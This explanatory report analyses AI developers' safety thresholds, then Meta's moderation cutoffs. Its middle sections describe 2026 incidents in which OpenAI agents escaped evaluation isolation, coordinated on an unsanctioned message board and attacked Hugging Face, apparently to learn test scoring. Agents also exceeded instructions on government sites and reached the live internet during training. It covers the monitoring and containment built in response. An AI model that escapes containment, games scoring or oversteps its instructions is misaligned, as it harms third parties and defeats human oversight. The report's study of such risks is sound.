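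Another change allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and lack of comparable protection, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

OpenAI's reason is that its safeguards achieve less once attackers can use a rival's model instead. This lowers r in the formula c/(rL) from the start of this report. If a safeguard would prevent 80% of the harm, but half of the attackers it stops would switch to the rival's model, r falls from 80% to 40%. The probability of harm then has to be twice as high before the safeguard is worth using.

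But several companies can reason this way in turn, and if each has to be only slightly more careful than the least careful one, their standards can all end up close to the lowest. OpenAI's condition on overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI's leadership decides whether the condition holds, and does so while the company is losing customers to the rival. The public announcement is probably the better protection, because outsiders can at least see that the standard has moved. Pressure from competitors later contributed to Anthropic's decision to stop implying that it would pause.

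### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's framework, first published in May 2024, describes "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. Like OpenAI's levels, they are mostly defined in words. One for cyber security describes a model that can help reduce the resources needed for high-impact attacks to a tenth of the usual amount or less.

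Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold on its tests below each capability level. The gap is meant to be wide enough that a model will trigger the alert before it or its successor can reach the level between rounds of testing. When a model triggers an alert, the company assesses how close the model is to the level, with outside experts if necessary, and draws up a response plan.

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for that cyber level in 2025. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the level itself but that a later version might do so within months. It decided to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, reached the same alert threshold, and the company again concluded that the model had not reached the level.

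The alert was useful the first time because it gave the company a reason to prepare while the model was still judged safe to release, but it could not do the same for Gemini 3 Pro. Once models routinely score above an alert threshold, the alert no longer shows how close they are to the capability level. The company then has to rely on the closer assessment to decide, as Anthropic did when its rule-out tests saturated.

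An alert threshold set a fixed distance below the dangerous level leaves less time to build safeguards when progress speeds up. In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. If effective compute grows 9-fold a year, a sixfold increase takes about ten months (log 6 / log 9 ≈ 0.82 years). At 81-fold growth, Anthropic's example of doubled progress, the same increase takes about five months, and the time left to build safeguards would also halve.

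### How common measurable cutoffs are

These policies rarely contain numbers that outsiders can check. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would accept, and few specified the capability level at which they would pause development.

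The policies have more in common in their procedures. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development, timetables for testing, efforts to bring out a model's full abilities, oversight inside and outside the company, and plans for updating the policy. A company can make all of these commitments without stating a score that would trigger any of them. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, presents thresholds as the way developers keep risks within acceptable levels, but few developers give a number for what is acceptable.

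OpenAI fixes its cutoffs in advance but omits the numbers from its framework. This restrains its staff, who would otherwise choose the cutoffs after seeing the scores, but the restraint works only inside the company. Publishing a cutoff isn't enough to keep it in force, though. Anthropic published one for self-replication in 2023 and demoted it a year later.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyber attacks, with safeguards reduced to show the full extent of their abilities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned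 message board and about 700 had joined the attack, which seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored.

The harm came from an evaluation, which is supposed to show whether a model is dangerous. The framework's approach to testing contributes to this risk. A cutoff on a test means little if the model refuses the tasks, so OpenAI needs a version that will attempt them, and that version is more dangerous while the test is running. A review that begins when the scores arrive is too late to prevent harm during the test.

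The models involved did not include Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI was still developing. OpenAI had not yet designated any model as Critical. For a model at the High level in cyber security, the framework required protection against the model's own misbehaviour before "large-scale internal deployment", meaning wide use by staff. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which models used tools.

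The 2025 framework had already warned that a model with strong cyber skills and enough autonomy might get past isolation and monitoring, and so undermine OpenAI's ability to control all other risks. But it listed long-range autonomy as a subject for research and set no threshold for it.

In response, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers, then gradually restored this work. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. People often call this the August pause because OpenAI announced it on 18 August, but Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates it to July. Anthropic said its own guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI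 safety standoff* (2026).

OpenAI also built a new monitoring system in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough and expensive automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If a critical security boundary seems to have failed, staff then have another 30 minutes to prove that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the work.

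Under that last rule, flagged activity stops by default, so a tired or hurried reviewer who accepts the default would err towards caution. In most reviews, accepting the default lets the activity continue. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, not counting the research that false alarms interrupt.

### Astra and the Critical level

While OpenAI was still dealing with the incident, its tests of Astra produced a separate warning. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber security. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been at High. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release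 of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. The evidence shows that the decision depended little on a numeric cutoff. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. But a perfect score cannot show how far a model's ability extends, and OpenAI also worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on this test, and also found and used two unreported flaws while taking it.

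Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. The Critical level describes a model that can do this in "many" hardened systems and for flaws of every severity, so OpenAI had to judge whether success against a few was enough. OpenAI decided it was, which was the more cautious reading and the more burdensome one for the company. This is good evidence that staff did not skew their interpretation of the level to avoid its consequences.

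The framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. But OpenAI stopped only some work and continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. It restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and, in the same post, declared its safeguards sufficient for release.

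OpenAI can defend this sequence. It had spent most of August strengthening the safeguards because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and acting on a suspicion is better than waiting for proof. But outsiders had not seen a Critical standard before OpenAI decided that Astra's safeguards met it. In 2025 the company had expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level, and on 18 August it was still promising a revision. In its September post, OpenAI required safeguards to "robustly prevent" serious misuse and to detect and contain unauthorised actions rapidly, but it gave no number for either requirement.

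OpenAI did publish some results. On tests that try to trick a model into helping with forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. That cuts successful requests from 41% to 8.5%, almost fivefold. An attacker can try more than once, though. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 would succeed is

1 − 0.915^20 ≈ 0.83

In practice, attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including classifiers and action against suspicious accounts. Still, one could not conclude from the refusal rate alone that the safeguards were sufficient.

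OpenAI also took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the July incident and tested whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never tried. This is a large improvement, but Astra's true rate may not be zero. If there were 100 tests, for example, zero attempts would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, or 36 agents out of 1,200. A model may also behave differently if it recognises what a test is for, as Hsu and Arnesen's experiments suggest.

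### The September pause

On 20 September an agent in a training run reached the live internet, although it was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case, a structured argument that the run was safe, "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The safety case also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but the monitors did detect the agent.

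OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Condon reports that the wider pause came hours after another disclosure, on 25 September, that OpenAI agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions over the summer. Some found access keys for Department of Education data, and others reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. The agents do not appear to have disclosed any non-public information. The evaluation organisation Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the education department's website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

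The pause ended on 1 October. In the meantime, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, an aspiration, because new behaviour can appear at each new level of ability.

Because OpenAI had documented its assumptions, it could see at once which one had failed in the September gap and which other runs depended on it. But writing the assumption down had not led anyone to discover that it was false.

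### The November rules

OpenAI set out new rules on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before the model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. Each move triggers a review, so a model that scores just under a cutoff is still reviewed. Before a release, OpenAI also examines alerts from employees' use, which gives the second review evidence of how the model behaves in real work.

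These reviews would not have prevented the two events that led to the pauses, because both happened during research, before the first review. OpenAI relies on containment at that stage. It trains its models without live internet access and has teams of models try to break out. If a model reaches the internet, the work pauses automatically. A central control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and output also stops if that system fails.

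Outsiders have started to examine some of this. Two days before the new rules, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire would evaluate its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They could test whether the controls work as described, which a capability score does not measure.

### Which events the capability levels caught

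The table sets the main events of 2026 against whatever made OpenAI act.

| Event | What prompted the response |
|---|---|
| Models break into Hugging Face, July | The break-in |
| Agents exceed their instructions on government websites, summer | OpenAI's later review of the incidents |
| Astra's cyber abilities, August | Tests and expert assessment under the framework |
| Agent reaches the internet during training, September | Monitoring |
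| GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to speed up AI research, by November | A High rating under the framework |

The framework caught the two changes in what models could do but none of the three cases in which models did something they should not have done. This is roughly what one would expect from its design. A capability level can identify a model that could break into a well-protected system, but whether the model tries depends on its training, task and surroundings. The government websites are the clearest example, because reposting public information takes no dangerous ability.

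The levels still have some use. Astra's Critical rating led OpenAI to isolate the model more strictly, monitor it whenever it was used with tools, and limit access to its strongest cyber abilities. OpenAI made these changes before anyone outside the company could misuse the model. The July incident alone might have led to some of them, but it gave no information about Astra, which had not taken part.

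There may also be far more missed cases than the table suggests. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general cited at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped testing environments, EconoTimes reports. The court has yet to test that allegation. If it is even roughly right, escapes were common enough that OpenAI could have set a trigger based directly on them, such as a review of all similar tests after the first few escapes. This would have required a reliable count of escapes, but no estimate of the model's capabilities.

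## OpenAI's proposed limit on pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, four days after OpenAI announced its new safety reviews, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit on pretraining loss for every leading AI developer. Pretraining loss falls as a model gets better at predicting text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggested that developers use it to compare models, agree on a value, and promise not to go below that value until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. He did not give a value, and OpenAI staff soon explained that this was not yet a specific proposal.

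### What the loss measures

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. To measure its loss, researchers give the model text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Suppose three such tokens had probabilities of 90%, 50% and 25%. The loss on each is the negative natural logarithm of its probability:

−ln 0.90 ≈ 0.11, −ln 0.50 ≈ 0.69, −ln 0.25 ≈ 1.39

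The average, 0.73, is the model's loss on this text, also called its log-perplexity. Perplexity is e^0.73, or about 2.1, so the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. If the model had given the third token a probability of only 1%, its loss would have been 1.80.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on code from its own codebase that is excluded from their training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main results: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Extrapolating from recent progress, Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct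 token was 37% for GPT-3.5 and 47% at a loss of 0.76. It would be about 50% at 0.68 to 0.70, though 50% has no special mathematical significance here.

### The case for one shared number

Pachocki starts from the idea that predicting text and compressing it are the same problem, since a program does not need to store what it can predict. He thinks most of the techniques AI companies use only make use of intelligence that comes from training a very good compressor. If surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression, loss can serve as a general measure of intelligence, even when AI does most of the research.

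He admits that he doesn't know what abilities will emerge next, and that companies may not be testing for them. This is a reason to use a measure like loss, because a capability test can only find an ability that someone thought to look for. Loss also has more room to improve than most test scores do. Anthropic's tests for AI research saturated within months, but a model can keep improving its predictions until the only remaining error comes from the inherent unpredictability of the text.

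A limit on loss would also avoid the main weakness of a limit on training operations, because loss, unlike a count of operations, reflects gains from better algorithms, such as those behind Anthropic's 2026 models. Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

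Pachocki wants the limits to use "other measurements" besides loss, because loss does not reflect the benefit of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures are also based on a small amount of held-out code. Publishing the figures helps competitors see where OpenAI stands, but Pachocki decided that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the idea and connected it to a White House accord in which AI companies had agreed to develop safety standards.

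### How soon models could reach 0.70

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take

0.06 / 0.022 ≈ 2.7 years at the old rate, and 0.06 / 0.156 ≈ 0.38 years, or 4.6 months, at the new one.

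Going from 0.76 to 0.68 would take 3.6 years at the old rate of 0.022 a year, or about six months at the faster rate. METR later put the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Across that range, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take three to eight months.

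Neither rate is a safe basis for a forecast. The old rate averages over an uneven period in which loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by only about 0.01 in the two years to o3. The new rate covers less than a year of models. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. If gw is right, the long-run average may be a better guide. Loss fell by 0.15 between GPT-4 in early 2023 and late 2026, or about 0.04 a year. At that rate, the next 0.06 would take around a year and a half.

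Anthropic's curve gives this explanation some support. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. A similar change at a second company, on different data, also makes it less likely that the acceleration is only an error in OpenAI's measurements. The philosopher Toby Ord had worried about such an error, and Mowshowitz mentions a possible cause, which is that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and its figures may not correct for this.

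In a research note of 5 December, METR found no matching acceleration at that time in two broader measures of ability, Epoch's capability index and its own. METR suggests that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, and that getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. OpenAI's models may have improved mostly in this way before 2026 and more through pretraining since then. METR presents this as a hypothesis, but if it is correct, a steep fall in loss does not mean an equally steep rise in overall ability.

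Even if the slower estimates are right, rival companies would have little time to agree on a measurement, a value and a milestone, and then develop monitoring that does not yet exist.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Kaplan's most damaging objection is that pretraining loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, because developers measure it before that stage. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the figures he used, which are scores from AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index.

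| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are 15.5 points apart on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year on the original index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. If the two versions have similar scales, the gap equals more than a year of progress. Kaplan found the same pattern in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

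Suppose developers had agreed in 2024 not to train models to a pretraining loss below 0.90. The agreement would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, a stronger model that scored 12 points higher.

This also weakens Pachocki's claim that surprising abilities come mainly from better compression. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as evidence that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pretraining. The mathematics results are better evidence for Pachocki, because they arrived as loss fell to new lows. But those models were also trained with reinforcement learning, so it is unclear from the results how much pretraining contributed.

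Kaplan adds that a limit on loss may push developers towards riskier training. A company that had reached the limit could still improve its models through reinforcement learning, so it would have a strong reason to use its compute there. This kind of training can teach a model to get a high score rather than do what people wanted. The move from GPT-4o to o3 brought a gain of 22 points with almost no change in loss, which shows how much a company can improve its models this way. It does not show that o3 was more dangerous than an equally capable model with more pretraining would have been. The claim that reinforcement learning is riskier is plausible but harder to test.

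### How developers could shift the number

Developers can also change the loss without changing the model's useful abilities much. Kaplan points to how a company organises training and formats the test. Zach Stein-Perlman, who had also criticised Anthropic's early cutoffs, thinks a developer could easily make a model's loss worse on purpose while hardly hurting the skills the developer cares about.

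The adjustment could be very small. To look like a model at 0.71, a model at 0.69 would only have to give each correct token 2% less probability than before, for example 49% instead of 50%, because

−ln 0.98 ≈ 0.02

A difference of 0.02 equals about seven weeks of progress at METR's faster rate and eleven months at the older rate. An inspector who saw only the final figure could not tell a slightly weaker model from one its developer had handicapped for the test.

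Even honest developers would get different losses because they split text into tokens differently. David Manheim, one of the two researchers behind the four forms of Goodhart's law described earlier, raised this problem on the day of the proposal in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He pointed out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Each token is then easier to predict on average, so the loss per token is lower even if the model understands the text no better.

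Suppose two models have the same total loss of 96 on the same page of text. A company that splits the page into 120 tokens would report a loss of 0.80 per token, while one that splits it into 150 would report 0.64. The second would be past a limit of 0.70, although both models predict the page equally well. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would correct this, and OpenAI staff replied to Manheim that an adjustment would not be hard. He answered that people who want a common rule in good faith should not leave others to explain why it needs adjusting to be fair.

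Differences in test data are harder to correct for. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own code, so Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare how fast the two curves fall but not their levels. A shared test would need text that none of the companies had trained on and that stayed secret, since a model can lower its loss by memorising the test. Someone outside the companies would probably have to hold the text and run the measurement. The choice of text also matters. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads OpenAI's chart as a record of how well its models predict unseen code, which is little direct evidence of their abilities in biology or persuasion.

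Manheim still thinks pretraining loss would be harder to game than most of the alternatives, unless a company deliberately sabotaged its own result. Mowshowitz would start by having every developer publish its losses, since the trend within one family of models is useful even when the levels are not comparable. Publication has already brought some of that benefit, since METR needed OpenAI's figures to measure the 2026 acceleration in the company's loss, and outsiders could check it against a second company once Kaplan had replied.

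### Several measures and outside access

Kaplan would jointly track AI's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. According to oaoage, Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others, and to keep working with outside evaluators who audit developers. Kaplan's main concern is that AI could start improving itself without human oversight. Evasion of monitoring and faster AI research are more closely related to that danger than pretraining loss is. He acknowledges that the evidence so far is preliminary and circumstantial, and that there is no reliable science of alignment yet.

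These measures have problems too. Benchmarks saturate, and outsiders can check little of METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. A loss curve takes much less work to produce and publish. Days before Kaplan's reply, Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete alternative to loss. Kaplan has now named the kinds of measurement he wants, but oaoage's account of them includes no cutoffs.

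Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than the argument over loss suggests, because Pachocki also wants other measurements. A combined rule could require a review when either loss or a capability index crosses a threshold. For example, a loss threshold of 0.90 and an index threshold of 140 would have triggered reviews of GPT-4.5 because of its loss and of o1 and o3 because of their scores. The combined rule would also produce more false alarms than either threshold alone. That is tolerable if crossing a threshold starts a review, but much less so if it stops development, as Pachocki proposes.

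The condition for continuing is less developed than the limit. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He expects today's auditing methods to become less effective as loss falls, and models to become more aware of when they are being trained or tested. A new monitoring method would therefore have to work on models that may behave differently when tested. Stein-Perlman objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, and doubts that anyone will find out soon. Anthropic's biology safeguards raised the same problem.

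Stein-Perlman also points out that a limit on finished models lets research continue. Companies would keep finding better algorithms and could advance very quickly once the limit was lifted or someone stole the work. He would rather cap computing power or, failing that, require delays before deployment. A cap that covered experiments as well as training runs would slow the research.

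## Meta's certainty cutoffs for posts and advertisers

Meta's cutoffs for posts on Facebook and Instagram lead to millions of removals a day, whereas an AI company applies its capability thresholds a few times a year. Meta lowered some of its cutoffs in October 2023, after war broke out between Israel and Hamas, and raised many in 2025 because it thought its software was removing too many harmless posts. Outsiders learned only from leaked documents that Meta used a much higher cutoff for advertisers suspected of fraud.

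### How a score becomes an action

Meta (2022) describes two stages. A model first predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech. A separate enforcement system then decides whether to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to a human reviewer. If the model's score is low, the system leaves the post alone. The system can also hide comments without deleting them. Each action needs its own cutoff because some mistakes do more damage than others. Deleting a harmless post is worse than demoting it, so deletion should require more certainty.

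The cutoffs also affect each other. Suppose a platform deletes posts scoring 0.9 or more and sends those between 0.5 and 0.9 to reviewers. If 1,000 posts score 0.6 and the scores are well calibrated, about 400 of them are harmless, and careful reviewers will keep most of those up. If the platform lowers the deletion cutoff to 0.5 in an emergency, the software deletes all 1,000. The lower cutoff catches more harmful posts, but reviewers no longer see the uncertain cases, where they are most useful.

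Meta ranks posts waiting for human review by how severe the harm could be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. This is close to multiplying the probability of harm by the size of the loss, and it uses reviewers' time better than a single cutoff would. Before Meta adopted this ranking, its reviewers spent most of their time on user reports, many about trivial or harmless posts. Software now settles some of those reports without a person.

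### The lower cutoffs of October 2023

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, hateful comments surged on Instagram, and Meta's managers tightened the automatic filters. When the comments kept coming, especially from the Palestinian territories, the managers tightened the filters again for those territories only. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Newley, 2023) contains the opening of the Wall Street Journal article that revealed this from internal documents.

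Meta normally hid a comment as hateful only when its software was 80% certain that the comment broke the rules. It lowered the threshold to 40% across part of the Middle East, and then to 25% in the Palestinian territories. US Senator Elizabeth Warren repeated the Journal's figures in a letter to Meta that December.

These numbers imply a judgement about costs. If correct decisions cost nothing, a cutoff of t makes sense when wrongly hiding a harmless comment is t/(1 − t) times as bad as leaving a harmful one visible:

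0.80/0.20 = 4, 0.40/0.60 ≈ 0.67, 0.25/0.75 ≈ 0.33

Meta therefore went from treating a wrongly hidden comment as four times as bad as a missed one to treating it as a third as bad, a twelvefold change. Some change is easy to defend during a war, when threats are more likely to lead to violence. But if the scores were well calibrated, 60% to 75% of the comments that Meta hid only because of the last reduction in the cutoff, from 40% to 25%, were harmless.

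According to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, Meta said that more of the comments from Palestinians broke its rules, so it needed a lower cutoff there to get the same results as elsewhere. The 40% cutoff had worked well enough in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt. Meta's explanation has some merit. If the war had made the odds of a violation five times as high as those the software was calibrated for, a score of 25% would mean a 5/8 chance of a violation, or about 63%.

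But this argument depends on the software classifying Palestinian comments as accurately as others, and Newley reports that Meta's tools worked poorly on the Palestinian dialect of Arabic. Around the same time, Instagram's automatic translation turned some users' descriptions of themselves as Palestinian into "Palestinian terrorists". If the model was bad at distinguishing harmless comments in this dialect from hateful ones, a lower cutoff would have hidden many more harmless comments.

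Even with a perfectly calibrated score, Meta could not have treated both places equally in every sense. With one cutoff for everyone, readers would have seen more hateful comments from the place that produced more of them. With separate cutoffs, a Palestinian lost a harmless comment that scored 30%, while an Israeli with the same score did not. Meta chose to protect readers, which harmed Palestinians who had done nothing wrong. It had publicly promised to apply its policies equally around the world, and some employees objected on an internal forum for Muslim staff, where one wrote, "What we're saying and what we're doing seem completely opposed."

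### War footage before the Oversight Board

Meta confirmed to the Oversight Board, an independent body whose rulings on individual posts bind the company, that it had lowered cutoffs, but it did not give the numbers. The change covered Meta's policies on violent and graphic content, hate speech, incitement, and bullying. According to the Board, it applied to content from Israel and Gaza in all languages. Meta called it temporary but had not reversed it by 11 December, more than two months after the attack. That month the Board ruled on two videos that Meta had removed.

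The first video showed dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. Meta's software removed it from Instagram under a rule against visible internal organs, then rejected the user's appeal because the classifiers still indicated "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules. Nobody at Meta looked at the video at either stage, according to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital*. After the Board took up the case, Meta found it could not tell whether any organs were visible. It restored the video behind a warning screen and said the post should have stayed up even if organs were visible, because the user had shared it to raise awareness.

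An appeal decided by the same kind of score as the removal will seldom catch a mistake, because it applies the same method to the same evidence.

The Board thought that the lower cutoff may have made matters worse. That is possible, but Meta's reason for rejecting the appeal suggests otherwise, since a video with a high score might have come down under the old cutoff too. The routing was more clearly at fault. Meta's policy allowed graphic footage that raised awareness of abuses, but the Board found that the automated systems did not seem able to put such a video behind a warning screen, and it was unclear whether they could send it to a person. If they could do neither, changing the cutoff would not have fixed the problem.

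The second video showed a woman begging Hamas kidnappers for her life. Meta's software did not use a certainty score to remove it. Meta had put a copy in a bank of banned footage, and the software removed every match. Matching saves reviewers a lot of work, but if an entry in the bank is mistaken or out of date, the software wrongly removes every copy. Meta tried to limit the damage by not counting these removals as strikes, the recorded violations that can eventually lead to someone losing their account.

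In this case the rule went out of date. The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* accepts that the removal followed Meta's policy at the time, but by late October families were sharing such videos to draw attention to the hostages. Around 20 October, Meta began to allow them from accounts on its cross-check list, which guarantees certain users an extra human review. Meta did not extend the exception to other users until 16 November, because it was unsure that it had enough reviewers, and did not announce it publicly until 5 December. The Board objected that Meta had always described cross-check as a way to prevent mistakes, not as a set of looser rules for some people.

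Meta said in a statement quoted by PBS that it would take no further action because it had restored both videos before the rulings. It also planned no further updates, because the Board had made no recommendations.

Two cases can show how a system fails but not how often. Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases of what it considered censorship on Meta's platforms, from more than 60 countries, and noted that they were not necessarily representative. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases without knowing how many similar posts Meta handled correctly. Most of the countries were also outside the area where Meta had lowered its cutoffs, so the lower cutoffs can explain only some of the cases.

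Evidence comparing Arabic with Hebrew is thinner still. An earlier study that Meta commissioned from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility found "unintentional bias" in policy and practice that affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently. Newley reports that Meta had too little Hebrew data for some of its tools to work well. In August 2024, The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* reported that Meta had a system for measuring the accuracy of its Arabic moderation but none for Hebrew. If so, Meta could not have compared its accuracy in the two languages, and it had no sound way to choose cutoffs equally fair to speakers of both.

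### Higher certainty from January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company's filters would need much higher confidence before removing anything, according to a transcript published by Tech Policy Press. The filters would look for illegal and severe violations, and Meta would act on milder ones only after someone complained. Zuckerberg acknowledged that "we're going to catch less bad stuff," as quoted in Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid*. He did not give the old cutoffs or the new ones.

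Meta had estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, not counting action against large spam attacks. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes switching off the automated systems that made the most mistakes, raising the cutoffs for others and sometimes requiring more than one review before a removal. The figures below are from Meta's later reports. Prevalence is the estimated share of all views on the platform that go to content breaking a given rule.

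| Quarter | Mistaken removals | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 10% to 20% of removals | 0.06% to 0.07% |
| Q1 2025 | US mistakes down by half | about 0.09% |
| Q2 2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75% | higher, no figure in the summary |
| Q3 2025 | under 10% of removals on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram | 0.19% to 0.20% |
| Q4 2025 | about the same, apart from a brief bug | 0.15% to 0.16% |
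| Q2 2026 | about 9% on Facebook, 8% on Instagram | 0.20% to 0.21% |

The fall in mistakes is less impressive given that removals also fell, by as much as half in early 2025 according to eMarketer's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. If a company removes 1,000 posts and 15% of the removals are mistakes, it makes 150 mistakes. If it removes only 500 at the same error rate, it makes 75 and can report that it halved its mistakes, although each removal is as likely to be wrong as before.

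The share of removals that are correct is a better guide. Meta calls this precision, and it is also known as positive predictive value. Meta first reported it in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), as more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. The estimate for December 2024 implies 80% to 90%. Meta may have measured the two differently. If they are comparable, removals became somewhat more accurate, but by much less than the 75% fall in US mistakes suggests.

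Meta also said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted that quarter. With hundreds of billions of posts, that could still mean hundreds of millions of mistakes.

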